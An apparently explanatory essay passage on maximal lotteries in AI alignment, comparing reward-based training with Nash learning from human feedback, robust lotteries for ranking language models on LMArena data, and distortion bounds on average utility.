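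Having more plans to choose from protects the minority only when the bloc's members want different things, so that some of them would rather side with the minority. A defender of maximal lotteries could reply that a capable AI would have many more plans to offer, and that one of them might give a few of the bloc's members more than the 0.01 that the harm is worth to them, so the harmful plan would lose its majority. But the AI could often combine those extra benefits with the harm, and the bloc would like the combination even more.

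A reader of Garrabrant's proposal suggested allowing only lotteries that every voter likes at least as much as random dictatorship. The minority would then keep its 49% chance of escape. The harmless plan wouldn't be allowed, because it is worth 0.99 to the bloc and random dictatorship is worth 0.51 × 1 + 0.49 × 0.99 = 0.9951. If the AI could add a benefit worth 0.006 to each member of the bloc, everyone would prefer the harmless plan to random dictatorship. The bloc would in effect be rewarded for not hurting anyone, which is the same problem that threats cause in bargaining.

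Cederborg claims more broadly that individuals need meaningful influence over how an AI forms preferences about them. A vote gives a person very little such influence, because one ballot among billions almost never changes the result, and it counts no more in the AI's decisions about the voter than in its decisions about a stranger. The objection also applies to summing utilities, since a large enough group with strong feelings can outweigh any individual.

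Cederborg's proposal to ignore preferences about other people that show no concern for them would solve the problem in this example if the bloc wants the harm for its own sake. Its members would count as indifferent between the two plans, so the other 49 people would decide. The proposal wouldn't help if the harm were a side effect. Suppose the bloc wants slightly cheaper electricity from a power station that poisons the other 49 people's water. That preference is about electricity, so it would still count, and the power station would win by 51 votes to 49.

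Designers could cover both cases by excluding from the vote every policy that would leave someone far worse off than a fixed baseline. Choosing the baseline would be as contentious as choosing a disagreement point. Some limit like this seems necessary for an AI that uses maximal lotteries on behalf of many people, because the rule gives the same weight to a voter who would lose a little as to one who would lose everything.

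## Maximal lotteries in training and testing language models

Voting over a powerful AI's policies is still a proposal, but researchers have already applied maximal lotteries to language models. Some have trained a model to choose among its possible answers by maximal lottery, and others have used the rule to decide which models are best.

### One reward for everyone

The standard training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model to these comparisons, which gives every answer a numerical reward. They then train the language model to produce answers with high rewards, while penalising it for moving too far from its original behaviour.

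The fit assumes that everyone shares the same rewards and makes Boltzmann-rational choices. An answer with reward r(a) should then beat one with reward r(b) with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). If people disagree, there may be no rewards that match all the comparisons. When every pair is compared equally often, the best fit satisfies

Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ p(a, b),

where p(a, b) is the share of people who prefer a to b, and both sums run over all the other answers b. The right-hand side is a's Borda score, and answers with higher scores get higher rewards. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell pointed this out for language models in 2023, although Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to Ernst Zermelo in 1929. The result assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each answer any number.

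Maura-Rivero and colleagues illustrate the problem with five people who rank three colours. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. A majority ranks blue first, but red wins 7 pairwise comparisons, blue 6 and green 2. The best-fitting rewards are about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green. The reward model therefore predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, when 60% prefer blue.

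Further training can turn this small gap into a large one. In the ideal case, the trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability multiplied by e^(t·r), where t grows as the penalty weakens. If the original model was equally likely to answer red or blue, red becomes 1.4 times as likely as blue when t is 1, and 21 times as likely when t is 10.

There is a case for red, since nobody ranks it last and two people rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable over ones that divide them, and that critics think this rewards blandness. They also note that many developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair of answers before fitting the rewards. The voting rule then counts how many majority votes each answer wins, and blue would come first.

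Real reward models can't give every answer its own number, because they have to score answers nobody has compared. Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that this can make them rank an answer below one that everybody likes less. For example, suppose a reward model can only add a fixed number of points per unit of humour and per unit of detail. It has to score four answers:

- a plain answer with no humour or detail
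- a funny answer with 1 unit of humour
- a detailed answer with 1 unit of detail
- a revised version of the plain answer, with 0.02 units of humour and 0.01 of detail.

For 40% of people, an answer's utility is its humour minus its detail. For the other 60%, it is three times its detail, minus its humour. Everyone prefers the revised answer to the plain one, by 0.01. But if people compare every pair and make no mistakes, the best fit to their comparisons gives about −0.29 points per unit of humour and 0.32 per unit of detail, so the revised answer scores −0.003, below the plain one's 0. The two answers are so similar that comparing them hardly affects the fit, which depends mostly on comparisons involving the funny and detailed answers.

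The theorem covers reward models that add up fixed features, which Halpern and colleagues call a convenient special case. Developers often train the features too, but Hollender and Kraiczy have extended the result to some more flexible models.

### A game between two models

In 2023 Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which doesn't give answers individual rewards. It uses the comparisons to estimate how likely a randomly chosen person is to prefer one answer to another. Training then becomes a game in which two policies answer the same prompt and the one with the preferred answer wins. A policy here is a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. The aim is to find

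max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′),

where P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a random person prefers π's answer to π′'s.

For a single prompt, this is the game that defines a maximal lottery. The probability of winning is 1/2 plus half the expected majority margin, so a policy that no opponent beats on average is a maximal lottery over answers. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove this and show that each indifferent person should count as half a vote for each answer, which happens automatically if indifferent people choose at random.

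Nobody can list every possible answer and solve the game exactly, so developers train the model against answers from its own earlier versions. They also usually keep the penalty for moving away from the original model. The result therefore only approximates a maximal lottery.

With so many possible answers, one will rarely beat all the others. Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out that there is still always a Smith set, the smallest group of answers in which each one beats every answer outside the group. If people ask for a summary of the French Revolution, for example, the set might contain many good summaries. A maximal lottery always picks an answer from the Smith set.

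They also compare a model that has only learned to predict text with a random dictatorship, because it reproduces what different writers would say. Writers who wrote more of the training text are more likely to be drawn.

Exact copies of an answer don't affect a maximal lottery, but Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can. Suppose people are evenly split between two answers, so a coin toss between them is a maximal lottery. If someone fixes a typo in one and the new version beats both originals by even a tiny margin, the maximal lottery always picks the new version. Language models produce many near-copies, so this weakness matters more for them than for an election with a few candidates.

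Nash learning also differs from the policy votes in the previous section because, apart from the penalty, it can treat every prompt as a separate election. This can produce a policy that everyone likes less than another one. Suppose three people share an assistant that will receive three prompts, each with two possible answers. Each person is outvoted on a different prompt, the one they care about most. Getting their way is worth 3 to them on that prompt and 1 on each of the others. If the majority decides each prompt, everyone gets 1 + 1 = 2. If the assistant always gives the opposite answer, everyone gets 3. A maximal lottery over whole policies could never choose the majority's three answers, because everyone prefers the three opposite answers.

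### Training a model to pick a colour

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested both methods on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google with about two billion parameters. They asked the model for its favourite colour. For each experiment, they generated 2,048 comparisons from an invented population. They trained one copy of the model with a fitted reward and another with a self-play method related to Nash learning. The table shows the answers each copy learned to give.

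| Invented population | Trained with a fitted reward | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Two rank red, green, blue; three rank blue, red, green | Red, almost always | Blue, almost always |
| The same people, without green | Blue, almost always | Blue, almost always |
| Three equal groups whose majority preferences form a cycle | Green, every time | Each colour about a third of the time |

Adding green, which nobody ranks first, changed the reward-trained model's answer from blue to red. In the cycle, the three colours have equal Borda scores, so chance differences in training led to the choice of green. The results match the theory closely.

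However, this was an easy test of self-play. The researchers removed the usual penalty, and during training they looked up in the data what percentage of people preferred each colour. With real answers, developers would have to estimate those percentages for pairs nobody had compared. The experiment shows that a language model can learn a maximal lottery over three words, but not that the method would stay close to a maximal lottery over long answers or an agent's actions.

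Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe some evidence from longer texts, in two earlier studies that trained models to write summaries. Munos and colleagues found that predicting which of two summaries people would prefer agreed better with human ratings than giving each summary a reward. Their Nash method also beat their reward-trained model. Calandriello and colleagues found that a related method did better than reward-based training. Both studies used another language model as the judge. Nash learning also aims to win head-to-head comparisons, so we can learn little from these results about whether it leaves people better off.

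### Choosing the best models

*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead applies the rule to choosing among language models. Its main data come from LMArena, a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site's leaderboard fits a single score to each model, the same way reward-based training scores answers.

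Khalaf and colleagues kept 37,109 of about 136,000 votes cast between April and July 2025. These votes compared 23 models in the four most common languages. About 70% were on English prompts, and the rest were on Polish, Russian and Chinese prompts. The maximal lottery picked Gemini 2.5 Pro with probability 1, although the model did worse in some languages than in others.

Their example of two language groups shows how sensitive the rule can be to a small change in the groups' shares of the vote. Both groups prefer model 1 to model 2 and model 2 to model 3, but English speakers prefer 1 to 3 while Spanish speakers prefer 3 to 1. Within each group, every margin is 0.6. If English speakers make up 51% of the votes, model 1 beats both others and the maximal lottery always picks it. If they make up 49%, the majorities form a cycle, and the lottery picks models 1 and 3 with a probability of about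 49.5% each and model 2 with a probability of about 1%.

Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose robust lotteries, which maximise the worst result over a range of possible group sizes. A parameter ρ sets how much of the total weight can shift between groups. If ρ is 0, the result is an ordinary maximal lottery, and if ρ is 1, only the worst-off group matters. In the example, the fully robust lottery picks model 1 with probability 2/3 and model 2 with probability 1/3. It wins at least 40% of the time in each language, whatever model it faces. Always picking model 1 guarantees a win rate of only 20% among Spanish speakers, because most of them prefer model 3.

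On the LMArena data, the fully robust lottery spread its probability over four models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. The researchers computed lotteries from 80% of the votes and tested them on the rest. As ρ increased, the win rate rose for the groups that had done worst and fell slightly for those that had done best. The gap between the win rates on the two sets also shrank, from about 6 percentage points to about 2, so the robust lotteries overfitted less. The gains were similar on HUMAINE, a set of 174,000 votes on 33 models, with voters grouped by ethnicity.

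The evidence that language groups disagree about particular models is weaker. They disagreed most about how Gemini 2.0 Flash compares with Opus 4, but the Chinese result for that pair came from only five comparisons and the Russian result from ten. The researchers smoothed the data to limit the effect of such small counts, but some of the apparent disagreement could still be due to chance.

Protecting groups also has drawbacks. Khalaf and colleagues prove that robust lotteries, unlike ordinary maximal lotteries, don't always pass the merging test. Someone also has to decide what the groups are. In the previous section's example, 51 people slightly preferred a plan that ruined the lives of the other 49. If the designers treat the two sides as groups, the fully robust lottery gives the minority a 50% chance of escape, slightly better than the 49% it had under random dictatorship. But if the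 designers counted a single dissenter as a group, the robust lottery would also give that person a 50% chance of overruling billions of people.

A small ρ is easier to defend because, by the paper's formula, about 2.5% covers chance errors in the sizes of the four language groups with 95% confidence. A much larger ρ is a choice to protect groups or to prepare for a different mix of users.

### How much average utility is lost

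Comparisons don't directly show how much people want things, so a rule that relies on them can miss the answer with the highest average utility. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this loss by a method's distortion:

distortion = highest achievable average utility ÷ average utility the method achieves,

in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 means that the method always does as well as possible, and a distortion of 4 means that it sometimes gets only a quarter of the best average.

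They assume that every utility lies between 0 and 1, and that each person makes Boltzmann-rational choices according to their own utilities, with the same β for everyone. The number of comparisons is unlimited, but each person may make only one. Even then, when there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

To see why, suppose β is 5 and one special answer has utility 1 for 2.5% of people and 0 for everyone else. Every other answer has utility 0 for that small group and 0.01 for the remaining 97.5%. When people compare the special answer with another, the small group almost always chooses the special one, while the large group chooses almost at random but slightly favors the other. The two effects cancel, so every comparison splits 50–50 and the data can't be used to identify the special answer. Its average utility is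 about 0.025, while the others average just under 0.01, so a method that can only guess gets about 1/2.5 of the best average.

Maximal lotteries, and so Nash learning in its ideal form, have a distortion of exactly D. The proof uses the fact that a maximal lottery wins at least half the time against any opponent, including the policy with the highest average utility. Call the lottery's average utility U and the best policy's V. Because utilities lie between 0 and 1, the lottery's chance of winning is at most

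1/2 + β · (U/4 − ℓV), where ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β.

The lottery wins at least half the time, so U/4 is at least ℓV. Therefore V is at most U/(4ℓ), which equals DU.

Without a penalty for moving away from the original model, reward-based training picks the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues prove that the Borda winner's distortion is at most D², and at least roughly β when β is large.

| β | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper bound for reward-based training |
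|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25 |

At β = 5, Nash learning is guaranteed to get at least 39% of the best average utility, and reward-based training at least 16%. Both guarantees get worse as people become more reliable, because mistakes reveal how strong a preference is. If people never made mistakes, the Borda count would have no guarantee.

The gap is much wider when developers keep the model close to its original behaviour. Suppose β is 10 and there are three answers. For 999 people out of 1,000, the answers are worth 0.1, 0 and 1. The other person gets 1 from the second answer and nothing from the rest. Almost all the comparisons are against the third answer, which nearly always wins. The second answer beats the third in 0.10% of their comparisons, and the first beats the third in 0.06% of theirs, so the second gets a higher reward than the first.

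This matters only if the model can't give the third answer. Suppose the original model almost never gives it, and the penalty stops training from changing that. Reward-based training then favours the second answer, with an average utility of 0.001, over the first, whose average of 0.1 is 100 times as high. Nash learning compares the two available answers directly and picks the first, which 73% of choices would favour.

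Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of reward-based training can grow exponentially with β in such cases, and that it has no limit if developers choose the pairs in certain ways. Nash learning keeps its bound of D when compared with the best policy that stays equally close to the original model. The exponential result relies on people comparing answers that are very different from those the original model usually gives. It is still unknown how badly reward-based training can do when people compare the model's typical answers.

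These bounds are a good reason to prefer Nash learning if average utility is the goal and the assumptions hold. But average utility requires a common scale, which maximal lotteries were meant to avoid. In the example with the special answer, the small group's preference counts for 100 times as much per person as the large group's. After range normalisation, each person would have the same stake, and any of the other answers would be far better than the special one. The same comparisons could come from a large group that cares just as much as the small one but chooses carelessly. The bounds exclude this case because they assume that everyone has the same β.

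They also treat people's mistakes as random. If most people believe a confident but false answer, it will win most of its comparisons, and models trained with either method will learn to give it. Maura-Rivero and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear what someone's choice between two sentences reveals about their preferences, or how much that choice depends on the setting. For example, a joke that suits a comedy show may be a bad answer at work.

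Developers could learn more by asking each person for more than one comparison. If the votes on two answers split evenly, everyone may be indifferent or half the people may strongly prefer each answer, and developers can't tell which from one comparison per person. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under some assumptions about how preferences vary, two comparisons per person are enough to work out the types of voters and how common each type is. Developers could then choose an objective other than average utility, such as one that favours an answer that gives everyone a utility of 2 over an answer that gives half of them 3 and the rest 1. The time people take to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel.
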